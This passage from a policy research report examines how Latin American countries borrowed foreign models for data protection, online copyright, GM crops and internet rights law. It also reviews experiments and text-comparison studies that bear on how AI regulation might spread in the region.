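Argentina passed a data protection law in 2000 that drew heavily on Spain's. Argentina then asked for European recognition that its data protection was adequate, according to a 2002 opinion of the Article 29 Working Party, the group of European regulators that preceded the European Data Protection Board. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 30 June 2003* granted that recognition and listed habeas data among the general rules protecting data in Argentina, so a local right helped the country meet a foreign standard. Agence Europe's *Commission decision recognises data guarantees on personal data protection* (2003) reported that Argentina's ambassador spoke of a year of negotiations and expected easier procedures for data transfers.

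Enforcement was weak. The supervisory office was part of the Ministry of Justice until 2017. The law set the maximum fine at 100,000 pesos, which was worth $100,000 when Congress passed it but less than $100 by 2025. The Center for European Policy Analysis, an American think tank, notes that the law still requires no impact assessments and that a 2022 draft to modernize it has not passed. The Commission nevertheless confirmed Argentina's status in January 2024, in what Baker McKenzie's *Argentina* describes as the first review of these early decisions. The reward seems to have encouraged Argentina to pass a law and apply for approval, but not to keep the law up to date.

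### Brazil's LGPD

Brazil passed its general data protection law, the LGPD, in August 2018, three months after the GDPR took effect. CEPA reports that those discussing the initial draft cited the GDPR as a model. But Brazil had begun work on a privacy law before the European Commission proposed the GDPR. Its Ministry of Justice held the first public consultation in 2010.

Brazil's legislators also changed what they borrowed from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) when they wrote Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD. The GDPR lists six grounds on which an organisation may process personal data, while the LGPD lists ten, including the protection of credit, which suits lenders. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher. The LGPD limits fines to 2 percent of revenue in Brazil, up to 50 million reais per violation.

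President Michel Temer vetoed the articles of Brazil's data protection law that created a regulator, arguing that only the executive could propose one, and then set one up under the presidency. The regulator gained formal independence in 2022 and imposed its first fine in July 2023, charging a small telemarketing company 14,400 reais (about $3,000). A year later it stopped Meta from training AI on Brazilians' posts for about two months. Brazil thus used its data protection law to restrict an AI developer before it had an AI statute.

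The EU granted adequacy in January 2026, more than seven years after the LGPD passed. MediaLaws' *Brazil and EU mutual adequacy decisions* describes the last stage of the process. In its draft of September 2025, the Commission counted habeas data and Brazil's freedom of information law in the country's favour. The European Data Protection Board mostly asked for more clarity about police and intelligence agencies' access to data, and the Commission responded by explaining Brazilian law in more detail. Brazil issued its own decision recognising the EU. The EU and the South American bloc Mercosur had signed a trade deal on 17 January, according to eucrim's *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards*. All this resembles Schwartz's account of Japan, which also includes a trade deal.

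The long wait makes it unlikely that adequacy alone explains the LGPD. Brazil was also seeking to join the OECD, and in early 2018 the news that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users made data protection urgent. Emulation and this scandal probably mattered at least as much as access to European data.

### Chile's postponed reform

Chile had a general data protection law in 1999, before its neighbours, but it created no supervisory authority and no administrative penalties, according to *Ley 21.719 Proteccion de Datos Personales*, a guide from Austria's trade promotion agency, Advantage Austria. Chile made data protection a constitutional right in 2018. The replacement law, *Ley Núm. 21.719* (Diario Oficial, 2024), follows the GDPR closely and creates an agency that can inspect and fine. Fines can reach 20,000 monthly tax units, or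 about $1.5 million. In *Los avances que traerá la nueva Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2025), the government's cybersecurity agency, ANCI, promoted the law as bringing Chile into line with the EU.

Companies had two years to prepare for Chile's data protection law to take effect on 1 December 2026, but the state was not ready. In May 2026 the Senate rejected the government's nominees for the data protection agency's three-member council. On 1 September the government proposed a one-year delay, according to Carey's *Gobierno ingresa proyecto de ley que posterga en un año* (2026). Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026) explains that the delay was meant to give companies and public bodies more time to adapt and the agency more time to issue its rules. The bill also proposed enlarging the council to five members.

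Marcelo Drago, who heads an association of data protection professionals, blamed the state for the delay and said it should last six months at most. In Cooperativa's *Experto criticó retraso de Ley de Datos* (2026), he complained that the delay rewarded companies that had not prepared over those that had spent money to comply. Less than two weeks before the law was due to take effect, Congress postponed it to 15 October 2027, according to 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026). El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026) reported that the final bill allows the council to be appointed early, and that the government expects the council to set out, before the new date, how the law will apply.

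The EU had postponed its high-risk AI rules four months earlier, partly because its authorities were not in place either. Chile had debated the new privacy law for seven years and had a mature European example to follow, but nearly two years after the law's publication, the country still had no working agency to enforce it.

### Copyright and the US–Chile trade agreement

In 1998 the United States passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which protects websites from liability for what their users upload if they promptly remove material when a copyright owner complains, without waiting for a judge. Lawyers call this "notice and takedown." American negotiators then wrote the system into trade agreements, including one with Chile that took effect in January 2004 and required Chile to limit the liability of internet services on similar conditions. Chile accepted the copyright chapter, among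 other terms, because it wanted access to the American market.

Chile took six years to pass the law. During that time, digital rights groups, including Derechos Digitales, campaigned for users' interests, and Congress changed the central step so that, under the 2010 law, a copyright owner must ask a civil judge to order the removal. A hosting company counts as knowing about an infringement only once the court has notified it. If the owner complains directly, the company only has to pass the complaint to the user within five working days. The law also added exceptions to copyright, including some for libraries.

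In 2007 the Office of the US Trade Representative put Chile on its Priority Watch List of countries it considers weak on intellectual property. The office still listed Chile in 2025 and still objected to its rules on internet services. Chile has kept both the court-order requirement and the trade agreement. The agreement made Chile legislate on a subject it might have left alone, but Chileans decided who would judge the complaints.

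Other countries responded differently to similar clauses. Mexico adopted notice and takedown without a court order in July 2020, as its new trade agreement with the United States and Canada took effect. Colombia's government withdrew its support from a 2011 bill on internet services after protests, and the bill failed. In April 2012, Colombia's Congress rushed through another copyright law days before President Barack Obama arrived for a summit in Cartagena. A vote that close to a deadline is good evidence of coercion. The Constitutional Court struck the law down the following year because, in the rush, the wrong committees had handled it.

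### Genetically modified crops in Argentina and Peru

Privacy law had one dominant model, but the United States and the EU offered rival models for regulating genetically modified (GM) crops. American regulators mostly applied existing law and asked whether the finished crop was as safe as an ordinary one. The EU treated genetic modification itself as a reason to require special approval, labels and tracing through the food chain. From about 1998 to 2004, the EU approved almost no new GM crops.

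Argentina set up a scientific commission on agricultural biotechnology in 1991, and its farmers began planting herbicide-resistant soybeans in 1996, the same year as American farmers. The country competed with the United States in soybean exports, so it was under strong pressure to adopt a cheaper way of growing them. Its regulators relied on ministerial resolutions instead of a new statute, and assessed each crop for environmental and food safety risks.

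Argentina's agriculture ministry also considered whether approving a GM crop would damage exports, a step that neither model required. For years Argentina generally held back varieties that the EU had not yet approved, because Europe bought much of its soybean meal. It did so even while challenging Europe's delays at the World Trade Organization. In 2020 it approved a drought-tolerant GM wheat on condition that Brazil, another customer, agreed to import it.

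Peru joined the Cartagena Protocol, the international agreement on moving GM organisms across borders, which Argentina signed but never ratified. In April 2011 the government issued a decree that set out how to assess GM crops. That December, Congress instead passed a ten-year ban on importing or producing them for planting, which it later extended to 2035. Supporters of the ban included organic exporters, small farmers, scientists who worked on native crops, and celebrity chefs, who argued that Peru's varieties of potato and maize were worth more than higher yields.

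Peru's ban on growing genetically modified (GM) crops is stricter than the EU's system, which allows them after approval, so it wasn't a copy. European caution made the ban respectable, but Peru's biodiversity and its lack of a large soybean industry explain it better. Peru still imports GM maize and soybeans for animal feed, and inspectors have found GM maize growing in the northern region of Piura. A 2010 law required labels on GM food, but a decade later the government had not issued the decree to implement it.

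Argentina has also made rules that other countries followed. In 2015 it became the first country to decide that gene-edited crops containing no foreign DNA would not count as genetically modified. Chile, Brazil and Colombia adopted similar rules within about three years. They may have learned from Argentina, which had experienced regulators and had already dealt with the same practical question. They may also have been competing with it, since none of them wanted its plant breeders to fall behind.

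Sometimes a technology was in use before the government had approved it. Farmers in southern Brazil planted GM soybeans smuggled from Argentina while a court order blocked legal approval. In 2003 the government had to either destroy a large harvest or allow its sale, and it allowed the sale. Governments may face a similar choice with downloadable AI models, since local businesses may depend on a model before the legislature has voted on rules for it.

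### Brazil's Marco Civil da Internet

The Marco Civil, Brazil's 2014 law on the rights and duties of internet users and companies, began as opposition to a cybercrime bill in Congress that critics said would criminalize ordinary online behaviour. In 2007 the law professor Ronaldo Lemos proposed that Brazil first define people's rights online. The Ministry of Justice took up the idea in 2009 with Lemos's research centre at the Getulio Vargas Foundation, a private university. They published questions and then a draft online, and received about 2,000 comments. They also used principles from the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, a body of officials, companies, academics and civil society groups founded in 1995.

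The first draft would have made websites responsible for illegal posts after a private complaint, much as the American copyright system does. After criticism during the consultation, the drafters required a court order for most content. Chile published its own court-order rule in May 2010, while the Brazilian consultation was under way. The two countries may have reached the same answer separately, since both had lawyers who distrusted private censorship and constitutions that gave judges a large role in protecting speech.

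The bill reached Congress in 2011 and stalled, largely because telephone companies opposed net neutrality, the rule that providers must treat all internet traffic equally. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the American National Security Agency had spied on President Dilma Rousseff. Rousseff declared the bill urgent that September and signed it the following April, at an international conference on internet governance in São Paulo. Although the scandal had little to do with net neutrality or court orders, it made an internet law a matter of national pride, and a finished draft was ready.

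Other countries then studied the Brazilian law. In 2015, an Italian parliamentary commission drew on it for a Declaration of Internet Rights, a charter that, unlike the Brazilian law, isn't binding.

Brazilian judges enforced the Marco Civil from the start, sometimes bluntly. In 2015 and 2016, some cited it when they blocked WhatsApp across the country because the company had not handed over users' data. In June 2025, the Supreme Federal Court held the court-order rule partly unconstitutional. Platforms can now be liable for much illegal content if they ignore a private complaint, and they have wider duties to prevent the most serious kinds. These duties resemble parts of the EU's newer law on online platforms, so the ruling brought a largely domestic law closer to a foreign one eleven years after it was passed.

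### What AI shares with these cases

Foreign pressure did more to get laws passed than to get them enforced. Argentina kept its adequacy decision even though its fines were trivial, and two decades of American complaints have not changed Chile's takedown procedure. Enforcement was stronger where people in the country had a use for the rule. Argentine exporters needed the check on foreign markets, and Brazilians with a grievance against a platform could sue under the Marco Civil. Peru's ban on GM crops is an exception, because it has strong domestic support but is still sometimes violated. Four cases are also too few to establish a general rule.

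The table compares the conditions behind each case with those for AI in Latin America.

| Rule | Export market at stake | Treaty hook | Visible harm | Domestic expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Services sold to Europe | None, but the EU offers adequacy | Secret files, data scandals | Many lawyers, few inspectors |
| Online copyright in Chile | The American market as a whole | Strong | Piracy, mainly a concern of rights holders | Copyright and digital rights lawyers |
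| GM crops | Huge in Argentina, organic niche in Peru | Cartagena Protocol in Peru | Disputed | Strong in crop science |
| Marco Civil | Small | None | American spying on the president | Strong |
| AI application rules | Some software and services | Hardly any | Deepfakes, unfair refusals of credit | Growing, often from data protection |
| Frontier safety rules | Very small | Hardly any | Mostly abroad so far | Scarce |

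AI application rules most resemble data protection rules. The same lawyers and regulators often work on both, and the EU again has a complete statute to copy. But the EU can't declare a country's AI law adequate and exempt its exporters from the AI Act, which binds companies that sell AI in the EU whatever their own country's law says. The EU can agree to accept certificates from foreign testing bodies. Companies in Latin America therefore have less reason to lobby for a European-style AI law than they had for a privacy law. Brazil's adequacy decision on data protection may still help indirectly, since the European Commission's *Joint press statement* (2026) with the Brazilian regulator calls the arrangement a basis for closer work on AI.

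The Chilean copyright case is the least similar to AI safety today, because no major trading partner makes market access conditional on having a law on testing frontier AI models. If one did, Chile's experience suggests that it would be worth negotiating more over whether a regulator, a judge or the developer decides than over the general duty.

As with GM crops, AI's long-term risks are disputed and there are rival foreign approaches to regulating it. Argentina could choose between the approaches to GM crops because it had scientists who could assess a crop themselves and exporters who knew what each buyer would accept. Few Latin American governments yet have comparable expertise for frontier AI models. They could more easily prepare a law in advance through public consultation, as Brazil did with the Marco Civil, because a consultation needs lawyers and engineers but no testing laboratory.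 Brazil had a draft ready when the Snowden scandal broke, and Rousseff signed it about seven months after declaring it urgent. A legislature that starts drafting only after a serious AI incident will probably have to rely on whatever foreign text is most readily available.

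## Experiments and interviews with officials

According to *How Do Public Officials Learn About Policy?*, a field experiment on policy diffusion, observational studies can't fully determine whether governments of the same party pass similar laws because they learn from each other or because their voters want similar laws. An experiment can, because the researcher randomly chooses which officials receive a piece of information. If those officials later behave differently from the others by more than chance would explain, the information or the way it reached them caused the difference.

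Most of these experiments concern local or social policy, and the main one on AI measured legislators' interest, not what they enacted.

### Brazilian mayors and research

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Brazil's mayors are directly elected and control a good deal of local policy, so they resemble presidents on a small scale. The researchers reached them through the National Confederation of Municipalities, a nonpartisan association whose conferences attract thousands of local politicians.

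The first experiment tested whether officials want research and believe it. In it, 764 officials, almost half of them mayors, estimated how much a programme to improve young children's cognitive skills would raise test scores in their own municipality. They could then bid for the result of a real study, knowing only its location and sample size. Each official had 100 tickets to bid with, from a lottery for a trip to the United States.

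The average bid was 45 tickets, which the researchers valued at about $36, or less than 1 percent of a mayor's monthly wage. Officials bid about 9 percent more for the larger studies. On average they bid no more for research from Jamaica or Colombia than for research from the United States. Most officials received the result whatever they had bid, so the researchers could also measure its effect on those who weren't especially interested in it.

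The table shows the average estimate, in standard deviations of test scores, after officials saw their first study. An extra year of high school in Brazil is worth about 0.2 standard deviations.

| Study | Sample size | Average estimate afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaica | 130 | 0.51 | +0.10 |
| Michigan | 123 | 0.49 | +0.08 |
| Colombia | 1,420 | 0.37 | −0.03 |
| United States | 4,667 | 0.35 | −0.07 |

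Across both rounds of the experiment, officials on average combined their old belief with the new result like this:

New estimate = 0.68 × old estimate + 0.32 × study result

On average, an official who expected a gain of 0.40 and then read that a study had found 0.10 would therefore move to about 0.30. But 28 percent of officials didn't change their estimates, and 15 percent moved away from the study's result. Some of this is due to rounding, since the tablet accepted only steps of 0.1. On average, officials did not give extra weight to results that confirmed what they already thought.

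The officials responded too little to sample size. The Colombian study was about 11 times as large as the Jamaican one. In a simple Bayesian model, officials should have given it 11 times as much weight relative to their earlier beliefs, but they gave it only 1.8 times as much. Hjort and colleagues can't tell whether officials trusted the small study too much or the large one too little.

On average, officials did not prefer studies from rich countries to studies from poor ones, or the reverse, but opposite preferences may have cancelled out. In a follow-up survey, some officials preferred the Jamaican and Colombian studies because living standards there were closer to their own, while others preferred the American ones. The experiment included only one rich country, the United States, and no Brazilian study for comparison. The result is therefore weak evidence about how a Brazilian official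 would treat research from Europe.

### From belief to adoption

The second experiment measured what municipalities did. Many Brazilians pay local taxes late or not at all, and randomized trials had found that reminder letters help. In one Peruvian trial, simple letters raised compliance by 10 percent, and letters that also mentioned that most people pay on time raised it by 20 percent.

At a conference for newly elected mayors in late 2016, Hjort and colleagues invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on this research. A local instructor presented the findings and handed out a short written summary. About 38 percent of the invited mayors attended. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which group a municipality belonged to phoned the town halls and reached at least one official in 81 percent of them.

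Attending the session raised the chance that a municipality used reminders by 10 percentage points. In the control group, 32 percent used them. The researchers compared all the mayors they had invited with all those they hadn't, because the mayors who chose to attend may already have cared more about tax collection. The invitation itself raised adoption by about 4 points, and the researchers scaled up this difference to allow for the invited mayors who didn't attend.

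The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly zero to 21 points. But tax officials' answers gave almost the same result, so the estimate doesn't depend on mayors telling researchers what they wanted to hear.

Mayors and tax staff in the invited group also had more accurate beliefs about how well the letters work, which suggests that the information spread inside the town hall. This looks like learning, but Hjort and colleagues admit that a recommendation from the same people without any evidence might have worked just as well. If so, the mayors were partly deferring to Harvard, Columbia and their own association.

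### American messengers in Peru

*International Diffusion of Development Knowledge* (Hawkins, Wolferts and Nielson, 2018) tested the effect of the messenger more directly. In July and August 2017, American and Peruvian students invited Peruvian government officials to a demonstration of a Spanish-language website that summarized more than 400 trials of development policies. The researchers randomly assigned officials to students, who stated their nationality. The analysis covers 2,251 contacts.

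The Americans received positive replies from 13.9 percent of the officials they contacted and the Peruvians from 6.4 percent. The gap was smaller for meetings that took place (7.2 and 4.3 percent). Some invitations also mentioned that colleagues had already accepted, but about 10 percent of officials replied positively with or without that sentence.

These results fit emulation of a prestigious country better than emulation of peers. But colleagues in a ministry aren't foreign governments, and an official who hears that a colleague is going may reasonably expect that colleague to pass on anything useful. Officials may also have been curious about the Americans or felt they should be polite to visitors.

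Peruvian officials favoured American messengers, while Brazilian officials put no extra value on American research. These findings are compatible if foreigners get more attention at first but their research is no more convincing once an official reads it. In that case, a visiting AI expert from an American or British institute might get a meeting more easily than a researcher from Lima with the same evidence.

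Hawkins and colleagues had planned similar comparisons in India and Tanzania. They dropped both because Indian officials almost never answered emails and Tanzanian officials' addresses were hard to find, so their findings may not apply to Asia or Africa.

### Ideology and willingness to learn

Officials may avoid evidence about policies they dislike. *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion* (Butler, Volden and colleagues, 2017) tested this with two experiments in national surveys of American municipal officials. The officials read short descriptions of other cities' policies on zoning and home foreclosures and could ask to learn more. Those whose ideology inclined them against a policy were less willing to learn about it. They were more willing when the description emphasized that the policy had succeeded or that members of their own party had adopted it elsewhere.

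Advocates of AI safety rules can't make much use of the first remedy, emphasizing results, because the rules have hardly any yet. They can use the second, because a conservative minister who dislikes regulation may be more willing to read about a testing requirement if another conservative government has adopted one. Such an example would help the rule spread but would be poor evidence that it works.

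### How voters respond to foreign models

Politicians may also borrow a policy because foreign examples make it easier to defend to voters. Linos (2011), in *Diffusion through Democracy*, argues that voters learn about foreign policies mainly from the news, which concentrates on large and nearby countries. OECD governments were disproportionately likely to copy the family policies of countries whose news their citizens followed.

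Linos also ran survey experiments that asked a representative sample of Americans about universal health care and paid maternity leave. One group heard nothing about a policy's origins before saying whether it supported the policy. Other groups first heard that Canada had adopted it, that most Western countries had, that the United Nations recommended it, or that American experts did. Support rose substantially when people heard about the foreign countries or the UN, and Goodman (2013), in *Linos Book Symposium*, notes that it rose more among Republicans than among Democrats.

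Linos argues that foreign examples reassure voters that their government's proposal is tested and mainstream. If so, people who know little about a policy should respond most. This was true for maternity leave, where news that most Western countries had adopted it raised support by 30 percent among poorly informed people and 16 percent among well-informed people. But there was no such difference for health care, or for the UN's recommendation on maternity leave.

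Goodman thinks conformity may explain the results as well as Linos's own explanation, or better. Even well-informed people changed their answers considerably, and some people may both know little about a policy and follow the majority because they don't care much about it. Linos replies in *Linos Book Symposium* (2013) that both explanations may be true, and that the health care debate of the time had probably left few people uninformed. Linos also concedes that the experiments show that voters respond to foreign models but don't show why. Conformity seems the more worrying explanation for AI policy, since it would spread a bad rule just as easily as a good one.

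Foreign examples can also put voters off. In *What Do Voters Learn from Foreign News?*, Chiang, Kuo and colleagues showed randomly chosen participants in Japan and Taiwan news about a trade agreement between South Korea and China. They argue that such news can produce emulation or backlash, depending on whether people see the foreign country as a peer. A Latin American politician who presents an AI bill as European may therefore gain some voters and lose others.

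### American state legislators and AI

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, studied interest in AI policy. In late 2021, they worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices an invitation to a webinar. They randomly varied whether the email told a story, offered expert information with a fact sheet, or only described the think tank. They also varied whether it emphasized technological competition or ethical and social harm. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

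The researchers measured engagement by counting clicks on the linked material, webinar registrations and webinar attendance. Compared with the plain description, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent, a difference too small to show that either worked better. These are relative increases, so if 10 percent of offices had engaged with the plain email, 12.8 percent would have engaged with the one containing expert information. Emails about ethics did as well as emails about competition with offices of both parties.

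Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, and so did states with less experience of AI policy. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) calls the first finding a dilemma, because the legislatures that most need information are less likely to seek it. Small legislatures in Latin America may have the same problem and rely on whichever text they see first, as some countries did with Chile's pension reform.

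A click is a very early step towards a law, and it may have come from a member of staff. The experiment also predates ChatGPT, so many of the recipients had probably not yet had to take a position on AI. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, ask how American AI policy, which seemed bipartisan at first, might become partisan. They combine a survey of 129 legislators in 44 states with case studies of debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. The sample is under 2 percent of all state legislators, and those who answer a survey on AI may be unusually interested in it. But if AI becomes a partisan issue, the reluctance that Butler and colleagues found should affect AI policy too.

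### What practitioners in Latin America expected

Interviews and panel discussions can cover national AI laws, which few experiments have studied, but they lack control groups. At a 2025 conference in Washington, Latin American lawyers and consultants gave several reasons for doubting that EU-style AI regulation would become established in the region, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP, 2025).

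Sepulveda, a partner at a Chilean law firm, said that Latin Americans trust their governments less than Europeans do. In a country such as Mexico, where state surveillance has increased, a promise that the government will monitor AI may alarm people. Sepulveda also warned that many regulators are still building capacity, and that imposing heavy obligations too early could drive companies out. A partner at the Argentine firm Allende & Brea added that Europe can impose strict rules because companies want access to its market, whereas a Latin American country that did so might lose investment.

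The panel preferred to borrow selectively. Sepulveda would keep risk levels, human rights protections and transparency, and scale them to local institutions. Alvarez, a consultant in Ecuador, thought this would be easier in countries that passed their data protection laws after the GDPR, because those laws already contain some of the necessary concepts.

There were few speakers, and their firms' clients would bear much of the cost of a strict law, though lawyers also earn money by explaining such laws to clients. Their forecast has been only partly accurate. Peru's decree of September 2025 borrowed much from the EU's Act within months of the conference, so European rules can at least become law elsewhere. The warning about capacity looks more accurate, since the EU and Chile have both postponed rules that their authorities weren't ready to enforce.

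Researchers who did fieldwork in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Uruguay were more hopeful about European influence. They argue that the region can use the Brussels effect to direct data and AI systems towards social benefit, and that governments should cooperate on standards. The panellists also wanted to keep parts of the European model, and the two groups disagree mainly about how much bargaining power Latin American governments have.

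### From tax letters to AI laws

Hjort and colleagues chose reminder letters partly because they are cheap, easy to send and politically uncontroversial. A mayor can order them without much help, and they bring in money that the mayor can spend. The session drew on six studies of their effect, and about a third of Brazilian municipalities already used reminders. Even so, most mayors who attended didn't adopt them. If attendees would otherwise have used reminders at the control group's rate, the session persuaded only about 15 percent of those who wouldn't have.

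A national law requiring tests of frontier AI models has almost none of these advantages. It needs a majority in the legislature, specialists and a budget, and companies may lobby against it. Its main benefit would be preventing accidents, and ministers can't point to accidents that never happened. An hour with a researcher would probably change far fewer votes on such a law than it changed decisions about tax letters. This comparison calls for caution, though, because national laws often depend on a few people, and a talk that convinces one of them can matter a great deal, as José Piñera's did with Bolivia's budget director.

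The 10-point figure applies better to small administrative measures. A ministry would need little money and no vote in congress to adopt a standard form for reporting AI incidents, or a list of questions for companies that sell AI to public hospitals. If another country had evidence that its form helped catch problems early, officials might well copy it after a short briefing.

The beliefs experiment applies somewhat better to AI policy, because it measured how officials respond to evidence in general. It suggests that many would take foreign research on AI rules seriously if someone showed it to them. But the officials barely distinguished a sample of 130 from one of 1,420, so they may rely too heavily on the first small study of an AI rule, or on one country's account of its own success.

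Researchers can't repeat the mayors' experiment with national AI laws. Latin America has only about 20 countries, and even with 1,818 municipalities, the estimated effect might be close to zero. But researchers could randomly assign legislators' advisers to different briefings from the same safety institute. One group would hear only the institute's recommendations, while the other would also hear what its tests had found and what they cost. Researchers could compare the amendments each group drafted. If the evidence made no difference, the advisers were probably responding to the institute's reputation.

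## Comparisons of the texts of AI laws and strategies

Researchers can't assign AI laws to countries at random, but they can compare the many bills, statutes and strategies that governments publish. Those who have done so disagree about the EU's influence. Some find that most of Latin America is following the AI Act, while others find that hardly any countries have imitated it. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they counted.

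### Hand coding and word overlap

In hand coding, researchers draw up a list of provisions, read each document and record a 1 for each provision it contains and a 0 for each it doesn't. Two documents with mostly the same 1s have similar content, even if their wording differs. But coding takes judgment, and readers may disagree about whether a vague sentence about human control counts as a duty of human oversight. Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, therefore had two people code every document independently. The two agreed on 86.3 percent of the answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73. Kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance and has a maximum of 1.

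Measuring word overlap, as McNicholas and Crum did for privacy laws, takes less judgment. Suppose an article in one law contains 20 distinct word sequences, an article in another contains 25, and 15 occur in both. Together they contain 20 + 25 − 15 = 30 distinct sequences, so the overlap is 15 of 30, or 0.5. The Jaccard distance is 1 minus this overlap.

This measure depends heavily on the length of the texts. If a legislature copied all 20 sequences of the first article into a law with 200, the overlap would be only 20 of 200, or 0.1. *Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem by searching for the best-matching passage in each pair of bills. Its method, which biologists developed to match genetic sequences, adds points for matching words and subtracts them for mismatches and gaps. It can match a proposed "compact for a balanced budget" in Alaska with one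 in North Carolina, even though the drafters numbered and introduced the two texts differently.

Linder and colleagues applied the method to about 500,000 bills from American states and found about 225 million matches. Half of these scored 18 or less, and only about 0.6 percent scored over 100. They checked the scores against tables in which a nonpartisan organisation groups bills on the same policy. Pairs with scores over 100 usually came from the same table, but most pairs from the same table scored lower. As with the privacy laws, a high score is therefore much more informative than a low one.

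### Boilerplate, common sources and translation

Bills contain a lot of standard wording, or boilerplate, such as the formula by which a legislature enacts a law. Two bills on unrelated subjects can match on these words alone. Linder and colleagues therefore reduced the score of any match that resembled many others:

Adjusted score = raw score × (1 − average similarity to 1,000 random matches)

If a passage scores 100 and its average similarity to the random matches is 0.4, its adjusted score is 60. A more distinctive passage with the same initial score and an average similarity of 0.1 would have an adjusted score of 90.

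Common sources are harder to correct for. Memon and colleagues studied the AI guidance that education departments in 35 American states and Puerto Rico had written for schools, and found 6,239 ten-word phrases that recurred across documents. These shared phrases don't necessarily show that states copied one another, because a nonprofit called TeachAI had published a model text that Wyoming used word for word and West Virginia and Utah adapted. The documents cited other states 61 times, but a state took something specific from the one it cited in only 8 cases. The phrase count also exaggerates the copying, since one copied 100-word paragraph contains 91 overlapping ten-word phrases.

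Brazil's and Chile's AI bills define an AI system much as the EU does, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Regulation in Latin America*. But the EU's definition came largely from the OECD, so the similarity doesn't show that the bills copied the EU.

Translation usually hides borrowing. The EU's Spanish text calls high-risk AI systems *sistemas de IA de alto riesgo*. A drafter who writes *sistemas de IA de riesgo alto* means the same thing, but the two phrases share only two of their six distinct three-word sequences. Translating everything into English by machine can make texts appear to borrow from each other when they did not, because the software may give different originals the same wording.

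Newer programs compare the meaning of sentences instead of their words, and some work across languages. But two laws on the same subject often have similar meanings even if neither drafter saw the other's work. *Semantic Alignment Between Normative Theories of Ethics* (2026), which uses eight such programs to compare the AI Act with ethical theories, cautions that similarity doesn't show which way ideas travelled.

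Similar administrative needs can also produce similar documents. Any public list of a government's AI systems, for example, needs the name of each system and the body responsible for it. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) checked which of 23 kinds of information each of these lists included and calculated the overlap for every pair. The average overlap was 0.53. Chile and Colombia had the most similar lists, at 0.85, but Mexico's list was almost as similar (0.83) to a repository of mostly European systems, so high overlap wasn't limited to countries in the same region. Lists that started within two years of each other were barely more alike than the rest (0.540 compared with 0.504), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Das and Guha conclude that similarity alone can't establish borrowing.

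### National AI strategies

Most governments that plan for AI publish a strategy before they pass a law. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) searched for strategies in 205 countries and territories and found them in 95. It hand-coded 74 national strategies and three regional ones, from the EU, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries.

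| Element | National strategies that contain it, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

Fewer than 30 strategies encouraged public consultation, and fewer than 30 focused on legislation and regulation. Governments thus agree on research and ethics in general but differ on human rights and public participation, and these differences have lasted. Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", in which a government adopts ethical language but does little to act on it.

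The figure for human rights covers only strategies that make human rights a goal. The codebook has a separate entry for strategies that treat them as a principle. The coding also doesn't measure how serious a commitment is, because a single sentence about research is coded 1, the same as a funded programme. Faveri and Bhasin don't report how often two coders agreed.

The study also says that strategies have converged faster since 2020, but its evidence for this is weaker than its evidence that they are similar. Its graphs show the raw number of strategies containing each element in each year, so the totals rise and fall with the number of strategies published, which peaked at 18 in 2019. A country that updated its strategy also counts more than once.

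African countries' strategies matched their regional strategy most closely. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that governments with limited expertise used the African Union's text as a template. This may be true of some recent strategies, but the African Union adopted its strategy in 2024, six years after Mauritius published one. Some of the similarity must therefore have another explanation, such as a common source or the influence of earlier national strategies on the African Union's.

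The study is least informative about Latin America, because it excluded strategies that weren't in English. Its main text mentions 11 exclusions, but its appendix marks 20 countries' strategies as being in other languages. Six of these countries are Latin American: Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic and Uruguay.

### Copying among American states

*Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation* (2026), an analysis of more than 600 bills from 2017 to 2025, found that American states rarely copied one another's AI bills, even though they share a language and most of a legal tradition, which should make copying easy. The copying that did occur was mostly limited to definitions. Repetition within a state was common, which Kim, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty* (2025), a dissertation that apparently uses the same bills, attributes to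 legislators reintroducing bills in later sessions and some filing duplicates in the same session. An automated comparison can easily miscount these repeated bills as diffusion.

*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) found similarly little copying from model bills, the templates that interest groups write for legislators. It compared 1,804 state and federal bills with three templates, one from a civil rights group, one reportedly from the software company Workday, and one from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative association of state legislators. A bill counted as highly similar if it closely matched at least ten sentences of a template. Twelve bills met this threshold for the first template, 9 for the second and 4 for the third, at most 1.4 percent of the total. The clearest case was a 2024 bill in Congress that followed the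 civil rights group's template almost sentence by sentence but left out its section on data security.

The ten-sentence rule would miss a bill that borrowed only a definition or one short article. Pham and colleagues also left out Puerto Rico's bills because their software couldn't handle Spanish, and call for multilingual research.

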